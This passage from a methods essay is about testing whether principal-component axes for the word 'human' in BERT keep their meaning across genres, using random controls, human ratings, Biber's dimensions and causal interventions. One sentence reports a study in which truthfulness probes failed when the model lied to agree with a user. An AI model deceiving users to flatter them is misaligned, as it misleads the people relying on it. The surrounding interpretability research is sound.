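To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by its scores on a neuron and divided it into five equal groups. For each of the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, they counted how often it appeared in each group and checked whether the counts rose at every step or fell at every step. Five different counts in random order have a 2/5!, or 1.7 percent, chance of doing this.

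| Number of corpora with a steady trend | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| A given one | 22.7–29.6% |
| A given two | 7.4–10.9% |
| A given three | 3.0–4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

If trends in the four corpora were unrelated, the expected figure would be 0.5 percent, the product of the four single-corpus rates. The 1.9 percent is well above that. The chance level of 1.7 percent applies only to a single corpus. The result is clearer when the trends must also go in the same direction. In about 1.6 percent of pairs, the token became more common in all four corpora or less common in all four, compared with an expected 0.06 percent. Global trends therefore exist, but most trends found in one corpus don't hold in all the others. Many of the shared trends involved very common words, such as "can" and "is".

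The test is also strict. A token that occurs 100 times appears about 20 times in each group, give or take 4, so a weak but real trend can easily fail to hold in one of the four corpora. The true share of global trends is therefore probably higher.

### Later tests across genres

The BERT study tested neurons and random directions, not principal components. Its vectors represented whole sentences rather than occurrences of one word, and it examined layers other than the last only informally. It called for replications with word-level vectors and other models. No one seems to have published a replication for the principal components of a single word, so the size of the illusion in that case is unknown.

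The closest recent test gives a much more favourable result, but for a different kind of axis. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. The stories were in five languages and ten genres, including letters, news and fables. Each pair's axis was the difference between the average hidden states of its two sets of stories. They computed the axis with one genre left out, then used it to classify the stories in that genre. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the median AUROC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.999 or 1.000. For honesty and deception, for example, AUROC is the chance that a random story about honesty scores higher than a random one about deception.

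These axes had an advantage because their names came first and the stories were written to match. The same two models also wrote all the genres, which probably made the genres more alike than real novels and scientific books are. In real chats and web pages, a judge model found the named concept in about half of the passages that ranked highest for it. That is a good result given that there were over a thousand concepts, but it is far below the near-perfect scores on the stories.

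If an axis found in one genre fails in another, the two genres may still share a different axis. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect false statements from the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers trained on facts, logic, fiction, ethics or definitions worked on the other four types, but did little better than guessing when the model lied to agree with a user. A classifier trained on all the types together worked on all of them. Similarly, an axis fitted only to fiction may fail in science even if analyzing both genres together would find one that works in both.

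### A test for one word

Suppose an analyst has found an axis for "human" in fiction and wants to know whether its name also holds in science:

1. Divide the books in each genre into two random halves. Fit the axis to the first half of the fiction and name it by reading and testing sentences, as described earlier.
2. Write down the label, including which similar sentences should score low, before anyone reads the science sentences.
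3. Score the science sentences on the fiction axis. Draw 50 from the top fifth and 50 from the bottom fifth, with no more than one per book. Do the same with the second half of the fiction.
4. Shuffle each set of 100. Ask people who know the label but not the scores to rate how well each sentence fits it.
5. Compute the AUROC, here the chance that a random sentence from the top fifth gets a higher rating than one from the bottom fifth.
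6. Repeat all of this with several random axes, without telling the people who name or rate them which axes are random.

All the sentences in a set come from one genre, so raters can't do well just by recognising scientific prose. With 50 sentences from each end, guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 percent of tests.

The benchmark is the label's score on the second half of the fiction. A label that reaches 0.85 there and 0.60 in science is probably specific to fiction, while one that reaches only 0.60 in both is a poor label even for fiction. Rating some sentences from the middle three fifths is also useful. If the label fits the top fifth well but its fit doesn't change over the rest of the range, the analyst has probably named a cluster rather than an axis.

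The label can also fail because scientific text varies too little along the axis. Variation depends on the corpus, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) show in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In a large sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, 30 percent of features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 15 percent for a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data. An analyst should therefore compare the variance of the scores in the two genres before rejecting a label.

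Mixing genres when choosing the top sentences is a weaker safeguard than reading a separate top list for each genre, because one genre can still fill the mixed list. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion partly because their top examples come from at least two parts of a varied corpus. But it notes that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest values occur in only one kind of text.

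### Random axes and random models

Labels for real axes should predict scores better than labels for random axes. A label can sound reasonable but predict nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a model label features and then use the labels to predict the features' activations on other text. Predictions from the label "actions performed by a subject or object" had a correlation of −0.11 with the real activations. The researchers also scored random directions and principal components the same way. Sparse features did far better than either in early layers but only slightly better in the last.

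A word's vectors may vary much less along a uniformly random direction than along a leading component, so the comparison would be too easy. A better random axis has more weight in directions with more variance. The analyst can make one by multiplying each of the word's centred vectors by a separate random number from a normal distribution, adding up the results and dividing the sum by its length.

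Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points. These restricted versions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The remaining parts still learned from the data, so the features were not entirely random. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

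Another control runs the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to photographs of people. The paper applies principal component analysis to 300 sentences from film reviews, using a BERT model with random weights. At the usual 5 percent threshold, some components correlated with whether the review was positive. The paper deliberately made no correction for the number of tests, and the authors don't expect the correlations to remain significant after one. An analyst who checks 20 components in each of BERT's 13 layers, counting layer 0, runs 260 tests and should expect about 13 false positives.

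Correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough, because even a model with random weights produces vectors that contain information about the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study of models that read chess games. Classifiers using a random model's vectors scored 0.89 at identifying whether a player could still castle, a property that correlates with the number of moves played. Similarly, a random BERT model might produce an axis that separates "a human" from "the human", because it still mixes neighbouring words into each vector. If a label works as well on an axis from the random model as on one from the trained model, the axis probably reflects surface wording and not something BERT learned.

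Automatic scores may not show the difference between a trained model and a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common measures for sparse autoencoders did not always clearly separate the two. The blind ratings should therefore also include axes from the random model.

### Why components swap or mix

The analyst also needs to know whether the same axis would appear in another sample of books. Principal components with similar eigenvalues often differ between samples, even if the word's usage is the same in both.

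Suppose the vectors vary along two perpendicular axes with true variances of 1.1 and 1.0, and the scores on them are uncorrelated. In a sample of 400 independent sentences, the covariance between the scores won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is √(1.1 × 1.0/400), or about 0.05. If the sample covariance matrix has rows (1.1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1.0), its first component lies at an angle θ from the first axis, where

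tan 2θ = (2 × 0.05)/(1.1 − 1.0) = 1.

The component has rotated by 22.5 degrees, so it is a mixture of the two axes. If the true variances were 2 and 1, a typical error would rotate it by only 4 degrees, because a larger difference between the variances makes the rotation smaller.

The components can also swap places because the sample variances have errors too. With normally distributed scores, the second axis has the larger sample variance in about one sample in six. With 6,000 independent sentences, this almost never happens, and the axes typically rotate by about 8 degrees. But 6,000 sentences from a few dozen books may behave more like several hundred independent ones.

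*Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) found this kind of mixing in brain scans. The study repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the components. A substantial part of the variation in the second and third components across resamples came from random rotations between the two.

For word usage, the usual bootstrap draws whole books with replacement until it has as many as the original sample. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) points out that drawing this many can misrepresent the uncertainty of eigenvalues whose true values are equal, and that drawing smaller samples solves the problem.

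The analyst then has to match components from different samples, since their order and signs can change. *Ensemble Principal Component Analysis* (2023) pools the components from all the samples, adds a copy of each with the opposite sign, and groups those that point the same way. This works when components swap places but not when they mix heavily. In that case, the analyst can project each original component onto the space of the first 20 refitted ones, as suggested for the "human" axes, and check that its length stays near 1. The length for a uniformly random axis would be only about √(20/768), or 0.16.

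### How similar two axes are

Two random axes in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/768. The cosine between two random axes behaves like one such coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√768, or about 0.04. If the analyst compares 20 axes from fiction with 20 from science, the largest of the 400 cosines would be about 0.11 by chance.

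These figures assume uniformly random axes. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, random axes that follow the variance would typically have cosines of 1/√50, or 0.14. So it's safer to compute the chance level from random axes drawn from the data.

A cosine can also make two axes look more different than they are in practice, because it counts dimensions in which the vectors hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

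*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

This measure is the correlation between the scores on the two axes. In the paper's experiments, it explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a classifier trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. In the earlier two-genre example, the first components of fiction and science have a cosine of 0.89. Their scores correlate at 0.98 on the fiction sentences and 0.99 on the science sentences, so the two components put the sentences in almost the same order.

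A low value still has several possible causes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares axes that detect a model's false answers in different datasets, and notes that cosines could be low because the datasets contain different kinds of error or because they differ in formatting and other artefacts. Between genres, differences in sentence length and punctuation could easily have the same effect, so it helps to repeat the comparison on sentences matched for both.

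Small samples can also lower the cosine. With eight stories per side of a contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues' axes classified new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but axes from two separate samples had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, the cosine was above 0.99. An axis computed without a given genre had a cosine of about 0.92 with the axis from that genre alone, so the genre changed the direction slightly. The cosine between the fiction and science axes for "human" needs a similar benchmark, which the analyst can get by fitting an axis to each half of the fiction and computing the cosine between the two.

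### Reliability and word frequency in brain-derived axes

An axis can pass these reliability checks and still have a misleading name. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, gives an example with axes from recordings of the brain's magnetic fields in 12 people listening to 60 stories in Chinese. Andric computed how closely the signals from different sensors were synchronized, then used a regression to predict these patterns from each word's frequency, its part of speech and the change in a GPT model's embeddings. Andric averaged the predictions for each word and used independent component analysis to find 20 axes.

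Andric compared the axes with word ratings, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is. Of the 60 combinations of axis and rating, 25 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Andric split the listeners into odd- and even-numbered halves, 12 combinations replicated with a correlation above 0.05.

These correlations are reliable but weak. Axis 2 had a correlation of −0.128 with concreteness (confidence interval −0.162 to −0.092). The interval excludes zero, but concreteness explains only 1.6 percent of the variation along the axis and would be a poor name for it. Andric's label for axis 2, animacy, has better support. Animate and inanimate words still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on this axis after controls for word frequency, length and predictability.

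Axis 15 had a correlation of 0.51 with the logarithm of word frequency. With the same controls, the difference between animate and inanimate words on this axis was only 0.13 standard deviations and no longer significant. When Andric rebuilt the axes without frequency as an input to the regression, the new axis 15 had a correlation of only 0.19 with the original. The axis therefore depended on information Andric had put into the analysis, and Andric describes it as supervised rather than emergent. Removing the GPT embeddings instead left the four main axes largely intact, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with the originals.

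An analyst can run a similar check on an axis for "human" by regressing each embedding coordinate on the neighbouring words' average log frequency, the sentence length and the word's position, then refitting the axes to the residuals. If the axis disappears, its name may describe only a side effect of one of these variables. But technical terms are rare, so this check would also weaken an axis that really separates technical uses of "human" from everyday ones. Comparing technical and everyday sentences whose neighbouring words are equally common would help distinguish the two cases.

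## Comparing axes with human ratings and known genre differences

Blind raters test only the label they receive. An analyst can also compare an axis with measurements that other people made for other purposes, such as ratings of how pleasant words are or counts of grammatical features in different genres. A correlation supports the label, because the analyst's reading of the sentences couldn't have influenced those measurements, but it doesn't rule out other labels that would fit the correlation just as well.

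### Evaluation, potency and activity

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as dirty–clean and big–small. Factor analysis of the ratings regularly produced the same three main factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Hollis and Westbury (2016) recount in *The principals of meaning* that the same factors appeared when people rated paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. The factors were not always separate, though. When people rated political concepts, they tended to rate the good ones as strong and active too.

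If language models learn these associations from text, their vectors might vary along similar lines.

### Projections on 28 chosen scales

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared a survey of 1,750 Americans with the layer 0 vectors of three Gemma 3 models. They used 301 single-token words and 28 scales, such as kind–cruel. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. For each scale, they built an axis in the model from ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–awful. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, divided each difference by its length and averaged the results. A word's position on the scale was the cosine between its vector and the axis.

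These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the table of 301 words' positions on the 28 scales. The first three components explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated, three components would explain 11 percent, or at most about 18 percent after allowing for sampling noise.

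The first component contrasted good with bad in both the survey and the models. The second seemed to measure potency in the survey, with "lazy" and "soft" at one pole and "sword" and "army" at the other. But in Gemma it ran from "plain" to "spicy" and "fiery", and Kozlowski and colleagues called it vibrancy. The third was roughly activity in both.

The components describe the 28 positions, not the full vectors, which have more than 1,000 coordinates. They can only combine scales that the researchers chose, and the 40 to 55 percent is a share of the variation on those scales. The choice of scales also affects which component comes first. Suppose ten of the 28 scales are versions of good–bad that correlate at 0.8 with one another, and the other 18 are uncorrelated with those ten and with one another. The first component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and explains 29 percent of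 the variance. If the analyst keeps only three of the ten good–bad scales, the first component explains 12 percent. Kozlowski and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out scales that were too similar to others.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) extended the comparison to middle layers. They put each of 360 words into short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the hidden states. In two Llama models, the correlations with human ratings on 32 scales ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

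The first component again matched evaluation. The second and third matched the survey's components less well, but the three-dimensional spaces spanned by each set of components were similar. Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of components in one space that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. With 32 scales, unrelated spaces would typically give correlations of about 0.3, but all three correlations were high. The survey and the models may therefore share a space but not its individual components, whose directions within the space are partly arbitrary.

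### Components of the vectors themselves

Hollis and Westbury applied principal component analysis directly to the word2vec vectors of 12,344 words. They compared the 300 components with eight properties, including word frequency and human ratings of pleasantness, arousal, dominance and concreteness. They labeled a component only if it and a property were each other's strongest correlates.

| Component | Label | Correlation | Next-best property |
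|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequency | 0.42 | Concreteness, 0.39 |
| 2 | Concreteness | 0.64 | Arousal, 0.27 |
| 5 | Pleasantness | 0.50 | Dominance, 0.36 |
| 7 | Dominance | 0.38 | Pleasantness, 0.33 |

Pleasantness and dominance, which correspond roughly to evaluation and potency, are only the fifth and seventh components, and no component was labeled "arousal". The model is different from Gemma, but this ordering is still a reason to doubt that evaluation would come first if nobody chose the scales beforehand.

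The label "frequency" passed the test but may well be wrong. The words at one pole of that component included "implement", "evaluate" and "strengthen", and those at the other included "cherub", "hussy" and "senorita". Hollis and Westbury suggest that the component may reflect power and action, or gender. Frequency explains only 18 percent (0.42²) of the variance along the component, so another label could fit much better. They could not test these alternatives because they had no ratings for power or gender. They left the sixth component unlabeled for the same reason, although "mango", "herbs" and "honey" were at one pole and "throttle" and "microphone" at the other.

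Even a much higher correlation can lead an analyst to misname an axis. Suppose an axis has a correlation of 0.9 with ratings of goodness, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with ratings of kindness. The axis will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with kindness, even if it is related to kindness only through goodness. An analyst with only the kindness ratings would probably name the axis "kindness". An analyst can check which name fits by collecting both ratings and looking at words that are good but not kind, such as "sunshine".

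### Ratings for the uses of one word

Published word ratings give "human" the same rating in every sentence, so they can't test an axis that separates different uses of the word. The analyst needs ratings of the individual uses. For example, ten people could rate how favourably each of 200 sentences presents humans, and the analyst could correlate each sentence's average rating with its score on the axis. A correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.60.

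Noise in the ratings limits how strongly an axis can correlate with them. If the averages from two similar panels of raters have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, even an axis that tracked favourability perfectly would have a correlation of only about √0.8, or 0.89, with either panel's averages. Collecting ratings for the most plausible rival label, such as how formal each sentence is, is also worthwhile.

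### Personality adjectives

Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study which adjectives people apply together to themselves and others. The best-known result is the Big Five: agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tested whether they could recover these traits from the language model DeBERTa. They put each of 435 adjectives into a sentence about how friends describe someone's personality, with two blanks before the adjective. They averaged the model's vectors for the two blanks, which reflect the adjective without being its own embedding. They compared the components of these averaged vectors with those from 899 sets of human ratings of the same adjectives.

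Each component has a loading for every adjective. To compare a component from the model with one from the ratings, Cutler and Condon used the congruence coefficient. For loadings *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, it is

φ = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / √(Σ*x*ᵢ² × Σ*y*ᵢ²).

Congruence is the cosine between the two lists of loadings. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages, so it can be high just because all the loadings have the same sign. The lists (0.9, 0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) have a congruence of 0.90, although their correlation is −1. This is less of a danger for personality adjectives, since a component can have a positive loading for "generous" and a negative one for "boastful".

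The first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Unrelated lists of 435 loadings would typically score about 0.05, so the resemblance is real. But only the first component reaches fair similarity under the guideline that Cutler and Condon adopted, which defines fair similarity as 0.85 to 0.94 and treats components above 0.95 as identical. Combining eight differently worded sentences raised the congruences to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81. Cutler and Condon acknowledge that they tried many models and sentences before choosing the main ones, which could have favoured a good match.

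Among the adjectives with the highest loadings, "amiable", "sincere" and "generous" fit agreeableness well. The second component contrasts "impetuous" and "excitable" with "sedate" and "restrained". This contrast is closer to energy than to sociability, and Cutler and Condon describe it as dynamism as well as extraversion. The third contrasts "exacting" and "strict" with "lax" and "gullible". The analysis recovered neuroticism and openness only weakly. The fourth component mixed them, with "emotional" and "melancholic" next to "philosophical", and only 7 of the 435 adjectives had their highest loading on the fifth.

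Known personality traits don't emerge from every analysis. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) sorted the embeddings of 2,818 adjectives into six clusters. The tightest cluster contained "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", and they concluded that basic features of the words had shaped the clusters more than psychological concepts had. When they clustered the items of a personality questionnaire, no cluster matched extraversion. These results don't contradict Cutler and Condon's components, because clustering puts each item in exactly one group.

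Some psychologists think a single general factor lies above the Big Five. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) describes such a factor in language-model data, running from socially undesirable to socially desirable traits. It correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in human ratings. That is strong evidence of a shared dimension, but the dimension could be a real personality trait or just how favourable each adjective sounds. Either would produce a high correlation, because people use the same favourable and unfavourable words in ratings and in texts.

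Adjectives that describe similar behaviour but differ in approval would help to separate favourability from behaviour. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who spends little, while "generous" and "extravagant" both describe someone who spends a lot. An axis for favourability would place "thrifty" near "generous", whereas an axis for spending would place it near "stingy".

### Biber's dimensions of genre

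Douglas Biber's work provides the best-established benchmark for differences between genres. He counted 67 grammatical features in texts from 23 genres of spoken and written English, then used factor analysis to find features that tend to be frequent in the same texts. As he explains in *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (1988), he named the factors by assuming that features occur together because they serve a shared communicative purpose, then working out that purpose from earlier research on each feature and close study of particular texts.

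For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts, so they belong to a narrative dimension. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) list all six dimensions in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*:

| Dimension | One pole | Other pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
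| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated |

*Multi-Dimensional analysis* (Biber, 2014) reports that two dimensions recurred in nearly all later studies, including those of other languages. Dimension 1 contrasts an "oral" style, rich in pronouns and verbs, with a "literate" style, rich in nouns. Dimension 2 is narrative. The remaining dimensions often depended on the language or on which texts were in the corpus, so Dimensions 1 and 2 are the safest benchmarks.

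*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) describes applying the method to new texts either by running a new factor analysis or by reusing Biber's original factors and weights. The original weights are better for checking an embedding axis because peculiarities of the analyst's sample can't affect them. But they come from twentieth-century English, so they may suit nineteenth-century novels less well.

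### Separating style from meaning

A single sentence is too short for these counts to be stable. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used the same features and put the minimum length for stable counts at 400 tokens. One score for a whole book would be too coarse, since style changes within a text. Milička and colleagues found that the later parts of human-written texts were on average 1.5 points closer to the informational pole of dimension 1 than the opening parts.

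A reasonable compromise for "human" is to take at least 400 tokens around each occurrence. The analyst can extract the features with pybiber, the program Nieth and colleagues used, and compute the six scores from the published weights. The analyst can then correlate these scores with those on the embedding axis, separately in each genre.

Pooling novels and scientific books can produce a correlation that exists within neither genre. Suppose scores on the axis and on the narrative dimension are uncorrelated within each genre, each with a standard deviation of 1, but novels average 2 points higher than scientific books on both. With equal samples, this gap raises each variance to 1 + ¼ × 2² = 2 and adds a covariance of ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1, so the pooled correlation is 1/2 = 0.5.

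Even a correlation within novels doesn't prove that the axis tracks style, because narrative passages may simply mention bodies more often. To separate the two, readers can sort a sample of sentences by how they use "human", and the analyst can compare average scores across both uses and styles. The numbers here are hypothetical:

| Use of "human" | Narrative passages | Non-narrative passages |
|---|---|---|
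| The body | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Rights and society | −0.9 | −1.3 |

The word's use changes the score by 2.1 points in either style, while style changes it by only 0.4 points for either use, so the axis mostly reflects meaning. If the novels contained hardly any narrative passages about rights, the top and bottom rows would differ in both style and meaning, and we couldn't tell from the sample which difference the axis reflects.

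The axes need a similar check for grammar. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) describes a first component that separates verbs from nouns. For "human", the equivalent would be an axis that separates adjective uses from noun uses. Informational prose probably contains more phrases like "human physiology", so such an axis could correlate with Biber's first dimension even if it captured only grammar. Repeating the comparison on adjective uses alone would show whether grammar explains the correlation.

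### Axes built from chosen opposites

An analyst can name an axis first and then build it from examples, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with antonyms, instead of finding an axis and then naming it. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) adapted this approach to BERT in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*. For each axis, they took two groups of adjectives with opposite meanings from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and subtracted one group's average vector from the other's.

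Opposites often appear in similar sentences, such as "the meal was good" and "the meal was bad", so BERT's vectors for them may be close together. Lucy and colleagues therefore hid the adjective in each sentence and had BERT predict it. They discarded sentences in which BERT gave the opposites a higher average probability than the synonyms. From the rest, they kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable.

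To check an axis, the researchers left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the axis and tested whether the missing adjective was closer to its own pole than to the opposite one. They started with 723 pairs of poles. With standardised vectors, 512 axes passed when they used selected sentences, compared with 468 when they used randomly chosen ones.

An axis can pass this check and still give scores that are hard to interpret. Health occupations were close to the "unhealthy" pole, presumably because doctors work with ill people. The axis measured that association, not whether the texts describe doctors as unhealthy. Similarly, a use of "human" near a "cruel" pole could come from a sentence condemning cruelty to humans.

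Lucy and colleagues also replaced every occupation with the word "person", so that only the context differed. The word itself influenced the embeddings more than the context did, so the closest poles were similar for all kinds of occupation. Useful differences appeared only after they compared each group with typical uses of "person". An analyst who places uses of "human" on a built axis should likewise subtract the word's average vector first.

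Built axes are better for testing a specific idea, such as whether novels present humans more favourably than scientific books do. But they may account for little of the variation in a word's use, and unlike principal components, they can't reveal a distinction that nobody thought to look for.

An analyst can also combine the two approaches by building 28 axes from opposites and projecting a discovered component of length 1 onto the space they span. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the projection onto 28 random axes would typically have a length of only √(28/768), or about 0.19. If the projection onto the chosen axes has a length of 0.9, some combination of the opposites describes the component well. If the length is close to 0.19, the component probably reflects something else, which the analyst can best identify by rereading the sentences at its poles.

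## Testing whether the model uses an axis

Human ratings can support the name given to an axis, but they can't show that the language model uses the axis to predict words. Suppose an axis for the word "human" seems to separate sentences about the body from sentences about rights. An analyst could make three claims about this axis, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
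| Uses of "human" vary along the axis | In books left out of the fitting, scores spread out more along it than along random axes |
| The model encodes the difference between body and rights there | Scores predict which of the two subjects readers assign to new sentences |
| The model uses the axis | Changing the score changes the model's predictions in the way the name implies |

Coherent top sentences are not enough for any of these claims, since random directions in BERT produce them too.

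### Encoding without use

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a property with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from hidden states. Barez and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model depends on it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained on nested brackets. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could identify that bracket, the nesting depth, and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected the model's accuracy, but blocking its attention to the open bracket destroyed it. The two results are not fully comparable, because blocking attention is a different kind of intervention from removing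 a direction.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a Gemma 2 9B probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

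A direction can even have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, both a probe and the difference between the two groups' average hidden states perfectly separated real places from invented ones. But adding this difference to the hidden states during generation made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

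### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which may have little to do with how much the model uses them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks trained on tasks they had designed. In one experiment, a small network received lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had an easy task, to output the value of a single entry, and a hard one, to output whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly.

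Each feature determined one output, so both were equally important. But *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

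The hard feature still controlled the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden states along the feature's direction and could flip the network's answer about it for every input without changing any answer about the easy feature. This took a smaller move than flipping the answers about the easy feature, which fits the variances. Both features split the inputs evenly, so with a tenth of the variance, the hard feature's two groups are only 1/√10, or about a third, as far apart as the easy feature's.

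The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10 percent of the inputs also accounted for less variance than features present in half of them. Part of that effect is arithmetic, because a feature that is either present or absent varies most when half the inputs have it.

The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In one type of image network, shape took up more variance than colour, although the network learned colour faster. In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, the identity of a noun took up more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because identity had more possible values. A subtle distinction in the use of "human", such as irony, could therefore be missing from the first 20 components even if the model handles it well.

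### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers can test whether the leading components are enough by discarding the rest and checking whether the model still works. Kitouni and colleagues did this with their nuclear physics networks and recovered most of the accuracy with relatively few components. They took this as evidence that the components were meaningful.

The result of such a check can depend on the data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 bracket sequences, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The second layer compares vectors to decide which earlier positions to attend to. The researchers simplified these vectors by projecting them onto their leading directions, which they computed from 1,000 training sequences.

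With only four dimensions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified models often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified models would therefore underestimate how well the originals generalise.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the original models less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap seemed larger where a prediction depended on one precise feature of the context, and smaller where several nearby clues could help.

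Components fitted to novels might preserve BERT's predictions for other novels but discard a direction that it needs for geology books. An analyst who claims that a few components are enough should therefore test them on a genre they were not fitted to.

### How much one short text needs

An informal experiment on Llama 3 8B suggests how much the leading components can omit. In the LessWrong forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) collected the vectors for a short text about the meaning of life from all layers, computed their leading directions, and then let each layer write only to the first *n* of them. The text became as probable as in the unrestricted model only when *n* reached 1,886, out of 4,096 dimensions. When the restricted model wrote a new continuation, it stayed on topic but used broken grammar.

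The figure depends on the length of the text. About 70 tokens in 32 layers give roughly 2,300 vectors, which can span at most that many dimensions. The text therefore needed about four fifths of the maximum, and a longer text might need more dimensions.

tailcalled describes the work as a few days of fiddling and "kind of a null result". The post orders directions by size, not by their effect on the predictions, so a better order might need fewer. Reproducing a whole text is also a much harder task than describing how one word's uses differ. Twenty components can still capture the main variation in "human", but they are far from a complete account of what the model computes.

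### Changing a score

To test whether a model uses an axis, an analyst can change a hidden state partway through the model, let the later layers run as usual and compare the outputs. Let *h* be the hidden state, *a* the unit vector along the axis, and *s* the score of *h* on the axis. The table shows four interventions on sentence A from the worked example, which has the vector (7, 4) and a score of 3.13 on the first component.

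| Intervention | New hidden state | Result for sentence A |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | *h* − *sa* | (4.2, 2.6) |
| Add a distance *c* along it | *h* + *ca* | (9, 5) if *c* = √5 |
| Swap in another sentence's score *s*′ | *h* + (*s*′ − *s*)*a* | (1.4, 1.2) with sentence C's score |
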